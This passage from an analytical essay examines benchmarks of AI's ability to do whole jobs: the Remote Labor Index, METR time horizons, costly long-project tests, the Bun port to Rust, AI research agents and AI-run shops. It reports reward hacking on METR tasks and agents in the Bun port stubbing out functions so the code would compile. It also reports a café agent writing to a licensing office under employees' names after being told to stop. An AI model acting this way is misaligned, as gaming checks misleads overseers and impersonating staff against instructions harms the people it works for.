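4. A perfect score would therefore show that AI can carry out well-specified tasks, but not that it can do whole jobs.

The premise about fixed requests clearly holds for RLI. The standard instructions to agents include "Do not ask any questions." The brief and input files came from the person who had already completed the project, and the developers asked freelancers for anything missing, so someone had worked out what the client wanted before an agent read the brief.

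Brand and Burnham acknowledge that isolating projects from a business matters less for freelancers than for employees. A client who buys a logo rarely explains the company's strategy. RLI covers a large part of the paid work of someone who sells one-off projects on a platform, so a perfect score by an AI would directly threaten that person's income. It would be much weaker evidence about a marketing manager's prospects.

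The premise about real jobs is based on how firms organise work now. Some of the work these tasks leave out exists only because several people share a project, and it could disappear if one system did everything. But the system would still have to find out what the client wants, and none of these tests measures how well it would do that.

The developers give two arguments for their test. Scale AI argues that freelance projects come with a clear brief, a price and a deliverable, so the test shows whether AI can replace a freelancer or only help one. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI that could do all current remote work, and wasn't merely fitted to the test, would probably have general abilities that it could also apply to new jobs. A calculator, by contrast, replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs they moved to, because it had only one skill.

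That argument is plausible for remote work as a whole but weaker when applied to a perfect score on RLI. The projects that the developers excluded depend on dealing with other people, and the remaining projects provide the least evidence about that ability. Mazeika and colleagues accept that a system with a 100% automation rate might still do worse than people on the excluded kinds of work. The two sides agree that a perfect score wouldn't be proof, and disagree mainly about how much it should raise our expectations.

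The score may be more useful when tracked over time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, asks what will happen to online employment when the rate reaches 80%. He is betting that AI's economically useful abilities will grow faster than people can find new work at which they have an advantage, and he thinks tests like RLI will help to show whether he is right. RLI can measure only the growth in AI's abilities, because its list of projects is fixed and includes none of the work that people might move into. It also doesn't measure economic benefit directly. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, warns against treating the pay or hours attached to a task as its economic return.

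Brand and Burnham want benchmarks that put complete work in the messy context of a real business. A smaller step would be to rerun some RLI projects, giving the AI only the client's first message and a stand-in client who answers questions and asks for changes. If scores hardly fell, the objection about fixed requests would be much weaker. The nearest existing evidence, GPT-5's weaker performance on GDPval's shortened requests, supports Brand and Burnham, but that model is more than a year old.

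## Measuring ability by the length of task

The Remote Labor Index gives each model a percentage, which stops being informative as it nears 100. METR instead measures the length of task a model can complete, based on how long skilled people take to do it, and this scale has no upper limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR chose this measure because the time people took on a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. Agents also seemed to struggle more with carrying out long sequences of actions than with any single step.

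### From timed people to a curve

METR measures a horizon in four steps:

1. *Time people.* METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They get much the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person 2 hours and another 8 counts as 4 hours. If nobody succeeded or nobody tried, a researcher estimates the length.
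2. *Run the model.* METR picks a harness using a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the model six to eight times on each test task and marks every run as a pass or a failure.
3. *Fit a curve.* METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time.
4. *Read off the horizons.* The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

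METR's main task suite for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. The shortest are 66 snippets of software work that take people seconds. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one of METR's longest tasks, which is to write code that matches payments across currencies and time zones without processing any of them twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

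The curve has two adjustable numbers. If *t* is the time people take, *h* the 50% horizon and *β* the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. Turning the formula round gives the horizon for any success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

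For 80% success, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

### A 16-hour model and a one-month task

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, a fifth as long. Its β is then about 0.86, and the formula gives it a 12% chance of completing a task that takes a month, which METR counts as 167 hours of work.

That 12% depends on the shape of the curve, which no data support at such lengths because the suite has no task longer than 30 hours. METR has also tried other curves, including the Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how long machines run before failing. In the table, both curves have the same 50% and 80% points.

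| Human time | METR's logistic curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 91% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 34% |
| 167 hours (one month) | 12% | 3% |

The two curves stay within three percentage points of each other up to 30 hours, so results from the suite could hardly show which is more accurate. At one month, the success rate predicted by one is four times that predicted by the other. METR found that both curves predicted results about equally well on tasks left out of the fit.

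For a 50% chance of completing a one-month task, the 50% horizon has to grow from 16 to 167 hours, which takes 3.4 doublings. For an 80% chance, it has to reach 835 hours, or 5.7 doublings, if the curve relating success to task length stays equally steep. Both figures assume that the trend and the curve continue far beyond the tasks METR has used.

### The measured series

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
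|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first three rows come from METR's January 2026 tables. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 rows include it. The Opus 4.5 row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

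In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. On the same day, it added a warning there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using.

METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take people about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is a little over three times the horizon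 of Opus 4.6, which came out in February, while Astra came out in September. The figure is second-hand and rounded, but the size of the increase fits the earlier trend.

### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on which models it includes. In January 2026, it was 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. The table shows how long it would take, at each pace, to get from the 16-hour tasks in the example to one-month tasks.

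| Trend | Doubling time | Months until 50% success at one month | Months until 80% success at one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 | 37 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 15 | 25 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 12 | 21 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10 | 17 |

A model with a 40-hour horizon would need 2.1 more doublings to reach a one-month horizon at 50% success and 4.4 to reach one at 80%. At the November pace, that would take about 7 and 16 months, respectively.

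The choice of tasks also changes the trend. On METR's previous suite of 170 tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Moving to the new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models were the same.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimates from the January data that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. The November figure shows no slowdown so far.

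The pace has also surprised people who work with the data. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, guessed in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours the next month, and if the November result is equivalent to a working week, it is close to her upper figure.

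### Too few long tasks

METR can locate the point where a model succeeds half the time only if its suite includes many tasks that the model fails. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. The upper end of Opus 4.6's interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

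Because there is so little data on long tasks, performance on very short tasks can distort the estimated horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

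A handful of tasks can change the estimate as much. Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when the tasks METR has published are excluded, almost entirely because they include five long machine-learning tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. The listed lengths of the longest tasks are therefore probably too high, since some tasks rank among the longest only because their length was overestimated. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

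However, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that horizons rise by 28% to 47% when the estimates include people who tried a task and failed. METR leaves these people out, although their failure suggests that the task is longer than the successful times imply. A systematic error in task lengths as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

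None of ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. If METR's horizons were all 2.3 times too long, reaching any given length would take 1.2 more doublings, or about five months at four months per doubling. That would shift a forecast much less than the choice between the 89-day and 196-day trends does. The slope itself could be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

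### Runs in which the model cheats

A model sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs. Several people then review the suspicious ones and have to decide how to count them.

Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take people 20 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. The success rate depends on how the evaluator treats the three cheating runs:

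| Cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon, with the slope from the example |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12 hours |
| Left out | 4 of 7 (57%) | 28 hours |
| Counted as successes | 7 of 10 (70%) | 53 hours |

METR had this problem on a larger scale in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating runs. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress at recent rates. METR does not consider these figures robust.

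Counting a cheating run as a failure makes sense for a client who wants finished work, because the client receives something that doesn't do the job. It may be too harsh for an evaluator measuring what a model could do, since a model that found a shortcut might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had been closed. Excluding cheating runs can also bias the result, because it drops the tasks where cheating was easiest, and those may differ in difficulty from the rest. Repairing the scoring program and running the model again would show whether it can solve the task properly, but METR would have to do this for each flawed task, and a repair can leave other loopholes.

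### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task. METR lists several misreadings of its numbers, including the idea that a model with this horizon works unattended for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

A model with a two-hour horizon may consistently succeed on some two-hour tasks and consistently fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on the old suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

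METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a follow-up, METR found similar trends in other fields but very different horizon lengths. Horizons were about the same for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for work that depends on looking at a computer screen. A model with a 16-hour horizon on code might therefore have a horizon of 10 to 24 minutes on such work. For a definition of AGI that covers all non-physical occupations, the shortest of these horizons matters more than the longest.

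The people whose work METR times are also new to each task. They haven't seen the code, don't know the client and can't ask a colleague about past decisions. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project might do an eight-hour METR task much faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do what an experienced employee does in eight hours.

The tasks also have a clear goal and a result that a program can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test.

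An employer can't safely hand over every task shorter than the 50% horizon. Under the break-even rule for delegation, a model that succeeds half the time saves money only if running it and checking its work cost less than half as much as a person. Some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more. By METR's formula, the 16-hour model in the example has a 99% horizon of less than five minutes, but METR says measuring such a horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Even a small share of broken tasks would make 99% success impossible.

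METR also does not count a task as long if people could simply divide it up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, for example, count as one-hour tasks. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to somebody who remembers the earlier ones. Projects lasting months usually also require collaboration with other people, which none of the tasks in the 2025 suite did.

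### Critics and real workplaces

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that the study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. That was reasonable when task length was doubling every seven months. The later, faster trend weakens the evidence against those forecasts, but the tasks are still mostly software, so the results still provide little evidence about AGI.

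Marcus admired the care that went into the tasks but called human time a flawed measure of difficulty. METR replies that human time predicts success well across its suite, but concedes that it is "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model. The two positions are compatible because human time can rank tasks well over a range from one second to one day and still be a poor way to compare two particular ten-hour tasks.

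Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that its human times come from a small, biased sample of people. He points to features that METR itself had listed, such as automatic scoring, few limits on resources and little penalty for mistakes. Top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired, so using their times would shorten the horizons. ErnestScribbler's results suggest that the choice of sample has much less effect on how fast the horizons grow. The objection about realism is harder to answer because it concerns a kind of work that the suite leaves out.

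Data from inside AI companies now allow a partial check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run models.

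Naam compares such data with the METR trend in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that the horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives estimates 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He acknowledges that METR expected a gap, perhaps as large as tenfold, because people who know a project work faster than the newcomers METR timed.

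METR's formula can be applied to OpenAI's figures as a rough check. Fitting it to the two bands, with each band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale as its length, gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These estimates are crude because a curve with two parameters fits any two points exactly, and both 80% horizons lie far below the shortest task in the data. Still, the 50% horizon grew about 2.6 times in seven months, which is equivalent to doubling every five months and close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon barely changed. If that pattern is real, agents at OpenAI are succeeding at much longer tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. In that case, Naam's argument is strong on reliability and the size of the gap, but weaker on the claim that progress in real work is much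 slower.

METR's November update tests some of what Witkin found missing. According to Newsroom America, which drew on MIT Technology Review, one task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that companies train models heavily on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. Such problems are easy to find in coding and mathematics but rare in choosing a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

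### When longer is not harder

The time horizon depends on success rates falling as tasks get longer. On the Remote Labor Index, however, newer models do no worse on projects that took freelancers many hours than on short ones. METR's main author on the method mentions a similar result from SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of paid programming jobs, where a job's price did not predict whether models succeeded. Price should roughly track hours of work, and he says he still doesn't know why it didn't predict success.

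METR's formula doesn't give a meaningful horizon when a model's success rate is the same at every project length. Suppose a model succeeds on 41% of projects at every length. The best-fitting curve is flat and never reaches 50%, so the model has no 50% horizon. If the next model succeeds on 60% at every length, an improvement of 19 percentage points, its curve never falls to 50% and its horizon is infinite.

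Length may matter less on the index partly because some long projects repeat similar work. A person who draws 40 illustrations for a children's book spends many hours on them, but an AI that can draw one well can probably draw the others. Debugging, by contrast, gets harder with length because each step depends on the last. AI also seems to fail on the index mainly because of poor visual judgement and clumsy use of design software, which can spoil a two-hour logo as easily as a 40-hour animation. Errors in the recorded hours would also weaken the measured relationship between project length and AI success, so they may explain part of the finding.

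Human hours are a useful scale for software tasks but not for non-physical work in general. Success on a 100-hour animation is weak evidence that a system could manage a 100-hour engineering project, and a 16-hour software horizon doesn't predict success on a 16-hour design job. Anyone applying METR's method to another occupation first has to check that success there declines as tasks get longer.

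METR has also tried measuring ability in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI and a person get the same improvement for the same cost. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

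Unlike a pass-or-fail test of task length, this measure gives partial credit and includes the cost of computing. However, it only works for tasks whose result is a single number that people can improve step by step, which rules out legal opinions and marketing plans. METR also considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, since it relies on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort involved.

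## Projects that take people months

METR's definition of AGI includes "complex, months-long projects", but most of the tasks it uses to measure time horizons take people less than a day. Results on these tasks would be enough to test whether AI can do such projects if a six-month project were just a thousand hours of short tasks done one after another.

Suppose a hospital group pays a manager to replace its appointment system, which takes her six months. Most of the tasks, such as designing a form or training a clinic's receptionists, take hours or days. In the second month the group buys another hospital, so the goal changes. In the third, she needs to know why one clinic kept its old phone lines, and the reason is an argument that nobody wrote down. The supplier delivers late, and all she can do is call them. She doesn't find out whether she chose the right supplier until the sixth month,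 when 40 clinics start using the system. By then she must have found most of her own mistakes, because nobody else knows the project well enough to find them.

Finding mistakes matters more the longer a project lasts. If each hour of work carries a 1% chance of a mistake that will ruin the project unless the worker notices it, a longer project is more likely to contain such a mistake.

| Length of project | Chance of success if the worker notices no mistakes | Chance of success if she notices nine in ten |
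|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 92% | 99% |
| 167 hours (one month) | 19% | 85% |
| 500 hours (three months) | 0.7% | 61% |

The two workers perform similarly over a day but very differently over three months. In practice, not every mistake ruins a project, so the table exaggerates the difference, but it shows why a good record on short tasks is weak evidence of success on long ones.

### Ngo's scale of AGI by length of task

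In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed treating AGI as a scale instead of a single threshold. A *t*-AGI is a system that can outperform most experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has time *t* for the task.

| Time the experts have | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| One second | Trivia, recognising objects in a picture |
| One minute | Questions about a short text, looking up facts |
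| One hour | Problem sets, legal opinions, most tasks in white-collar jobs |
| One day | Negotiating a deal, reviewing a scientific paper, building a new app |
| One month | Founding a start-up, supervising a large project, making a scientific discovery |
| One year | Nearly everything |

A model with a one-week time horizon on METR's tasks isn't necessarily a one-week AGI on Ngo's scale, because that horizon can rise through gains on software tasks alone, while a one-week AGI must do well on most kinds of cognitive work.

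Ngo stops at a year because he thinks people can almost always split longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole, though he says such knowledge often helps. He doesn't claim that month-long projects also split into parts that take a day. If they did, a system that was reliable for a day could do them all, and nobody would need a separate test of long projects. He regards staying coherent over time as a very difficult problem, even for people.

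Some projects are much easier to divide among people than others. When programmers translate a program into another programming language, for example, the old program determines what every part must do, so one person can translate a file without knowing much about the rest. But somebody first has to read the whole program and decide on the rules that all the files share.

A doctoral student can hand over a literature search or a batch of experiments, but nobody could list all the parts of her project at the start. She chooses her third experiment because of an odd result in the first, and if the second shows that her question was a poor one, she may have to abandon a year's work.

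A salesperson who covers a region for a year might make 600 calls, none longer than an hour, but the calls depend on each other. If she gives one builder a discount in March, his competitors know about it by May, and a customer who complained about a late delivery expects her to remember it. Notes can carry much of this from one call to the next if whoever wrote them knew what would matter later. Splitting the job into calls also doesn't shorten it, because customers buy when their budgets allow.

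Ngo's claim therefore holds best for the rewrite, where the finished result is known in advance. In the other two projects, deciding how to split the work requires knowledge that is missing from the separate parts.

### The cost of a proper test

Few tasks in GDPval would take a person a month or more, and METR's main suite for most of 2026 had none. No benchmark has a full set of month-long projects, partly because of the cost.

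Suppose an evaluator wants 30 projects of a month each and pays three people to do every one, at 100 dollars an hour. The human baseline alone costs

30 × 3 × 167 × 100 = 1,503,000 dollars.

A test with 30 six-month projects costs about 9 million, not counting writing the projects, judging the results, running the AI and replacing people who give up. The result is a rough estimate. If a system succeeds on 15 of the 30 projects, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 68%.

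The evaluator also has to find 90 professionals who can each spare a month. AI agents can write software much faster than people, but they can't hurry a customer or a licensing office, so some tests would take the AI months too. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will more than triple during a six-month test, and the result will apply to an old model.

Each project also gives only one clean score. Once its solution is public, developers may train later models on it. Nobody can reset a real sales region to test a second system or repeat a run, because the customers remember the first attempt. Without repeated runs, it is harder to separate skill from luck.

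METR researchers expect tasks to become exponentially harder to build and time as they get longer. They also expect longer tasks to be less realistic, because most work that takes people more than 16 hours isn't self-contained. METR and Epoch AI tried a cheaper source of long tasks, MirrorCode, in which a model has to rebuild existing software. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch AI thought would take an engineer weeks. A METR researcher later said that the tasks were less representative than the existing ones and that models had partly saturated the suite while it was still in development.

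The researchers have proposed three substitutes for timing people on ever longer tasks:

- *AI judges of difficulty.* Evaluators would calibrate a model on tasks of known length and have it estimate the length of new ones. It would have to judge month-long projects after calibration on much shorter tasks, and the Remote Labor Index's automated judge failed when the work changed in a similar way.
- *Cheaper human data.* Evaluators would collect timings from people by some method that scales better than hiring them to repeat each task.
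- *Records of ordinary use.* Researchers would study what people already do with AI. Such records contain only the work that somebody chose to delegate.

Many of the new measures wouldn't use human hours. One METR researcher thinks that next year METR may be able to tell whether AI makes people ten times as productive, but not whether a model's time horizon exceeds 200 hours, just over a month of full-time work.

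Most of the direct evidence about longer projects comes from single trials. One success shows that a system can complete a project but not how often it would, and the trial may have been reported only because it succeeded.

### Porting Bun to Rust in 11 days

Bun is a widely used program that runs and packages JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and he was tired of the resulting crashes and memory leaks. In May 2026, he had an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 translate it into Rust, a language that prevents many such errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation in detail. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

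The job was to translate 535,496 lines in 1,448 files without changing what the program did. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at a time. One translated a file, two others looked for errors in the translation, and a fourth corrected them. The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* notes that rewrites by people often overrun, and that one estimated at nine months can take more than two years.

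Sumner intervened often. He spent about three hours agreeing on translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on the rest. For most of the 11 days, he watched the agents and changed their instructions when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to overwrite one another's work, so he banned the commands that caused this. When he wanted every part to compile, the agents replaced functions that caused trouble with empty placeholders. He then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

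The new version had to pass Bun's own test suite, which makes more than a million checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in. Sumner merged it once every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. He also read much of the code. Users still ran into 19 known new faults that the tests had missed, and the team has since fixed them. One came from a line of code that looks almost the same in both languages but that Rust leaves out of finished programs.

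The project was about as easy to split up and check as a year-long project can be. The old program served as an exact specification, and the test suite Bun's team had built over years gave feedback within hours. A person supplied the shared rules and noticed when the method was failing. The port is strong evidence that one engineer with AI can do work that would take a small team a year, but not that an AI could have done it alone.

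A single port also can't show how often such attempts succeed. At 100 dollars an hour, three engineers cost about 600,000 dollars a year. By the break-even rule for delegation, an attempt that costs 165,000 dollars pays only if it succeeds more than about 28% of the time, even before counting the supervisor's hours. One success doesn't establish a rate that high. Sumner didn't expect the port to work and had planned to spend a week finding out. If it had failed, he might have returned to his earlier plan without writing about it, as other engineers may have done.

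### Research that the original authors rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose projects with no test suite. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. It had to answer each question and write a paper good enough for the same conference. The original authors, who had spent months on the question, then graded the result.

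Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for experiments and full internet access. The researchers intervened three times, to fix a bug in the harness, extend the original deadline by 24 hours and ask for a more readable rewrite.

The authors gave one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other's 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them and settled for weaker ones. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but stopped after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

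AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the same problems in time to fix them. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again, even though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also lost track of explicit instructions, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw most of the same faults, although this agent used up its budget in just over two days. It also found a real-world dataset, whereas the first agent had mostly worked without real-world data.

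Two rejections are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. A system that produced an acceptable paper 78% of the time would still fail twice in a row about one time in twenty. The same faults appeared in each run, which makes the result more convincing. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published the reviews, and the logs where they could, so others can check their interpretation. Newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested, and Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do this kind of research, so they couldn't test the company's strongest model.

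Their design avoids a problem with an older kind of test, in which developers submit AI-written papers to conferences. Acceptance depends heavily on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance and the developer submits 20, the chance that at least one is accepted is 88%.

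### Shops run by AI agents

A shop depends on suppliers, staff and customers, and its owner learns only slowly whether early decisions were good. Running one is therefore more like the sales region example than the software rewrite. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, has set up several shops.

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes about a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The agent lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling metal cubes at a loss. A December 2025 report under the same title covers a second phase with newer models, better tools and branches in New York and London. Weeks with losses largely disappeared in that phase.

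Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before answering customers. Adding an AI chief executive helped less. It approved about eight lenient requests for every one it refused, and because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, it missed many of the same problems. Neither agent objected when an engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions in advance. A staff member pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

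In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and put a Claude-based agent called Luna in charge. Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and two human employees to manage, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

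Accounts differ on how independent the agents are. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the premise of the office shop as a business run "with no human input". By Anthropic's account, the agent had to check with a person before every purchase and needed "a great deal of human support". Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, describes most orders, prices and schedules at the San Francisco shop as the agent's own decisions. A human board deals with broken tools and strategic doubts. Andon Labs legally employs the workers, and its team handles personnel matters, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

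The same summary puts the shop's early loss at about 13,000 dollars. Luna estimated that the shop needed about 500 dollars a day to break even, and rent takes up half of that. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's account of a shop with no customers that was still losing money. Andon Labs' co-founder Axel Backlund, quoted in *When an AI agent opens a new store*, says of Luna that "she can do all of those tasks individually" but may lack something strategic. If he is right, the shop shows that a system can be able to do each task in a project without being able to do the whole project.

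Memory has been a problem too. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna fired someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of a policy it had written.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, run by an agent based on Google's Gemini. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's report that the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, the agent also wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an employee's name and, after being told to stop, wrote again under another employee's name. By early May, the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of goods and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

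Profit is harder to game than graders' scores, but nobody gave a person the same lease and budget for comparison, and many new shops lose money in their first months. Andon Labs says it wants to find out where agents fail, not to earn retail margins. Newspapers are also more likely to report the eggs than a week of sensible orders, so their stories probably make the agents look worse than they are. Reports on software projects have the opposite bias because they favor successes.

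### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, the entrepreneurship professor who writes One Useful Thing, gave Fable 5.2 several projects that he thinks would have taken people months. He set the projects himself, judged the results and chose which to write about. His reports are useful mainly because he records what he had to correct.

One request was to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable built a website covering all 35 major works on the syllabus, and checks by Mollick and other AI systems found no major factual errors. He rejected the first version as tedious and the second as childish. Fable also wrote confident interpretations of the poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but found none of them on its own.

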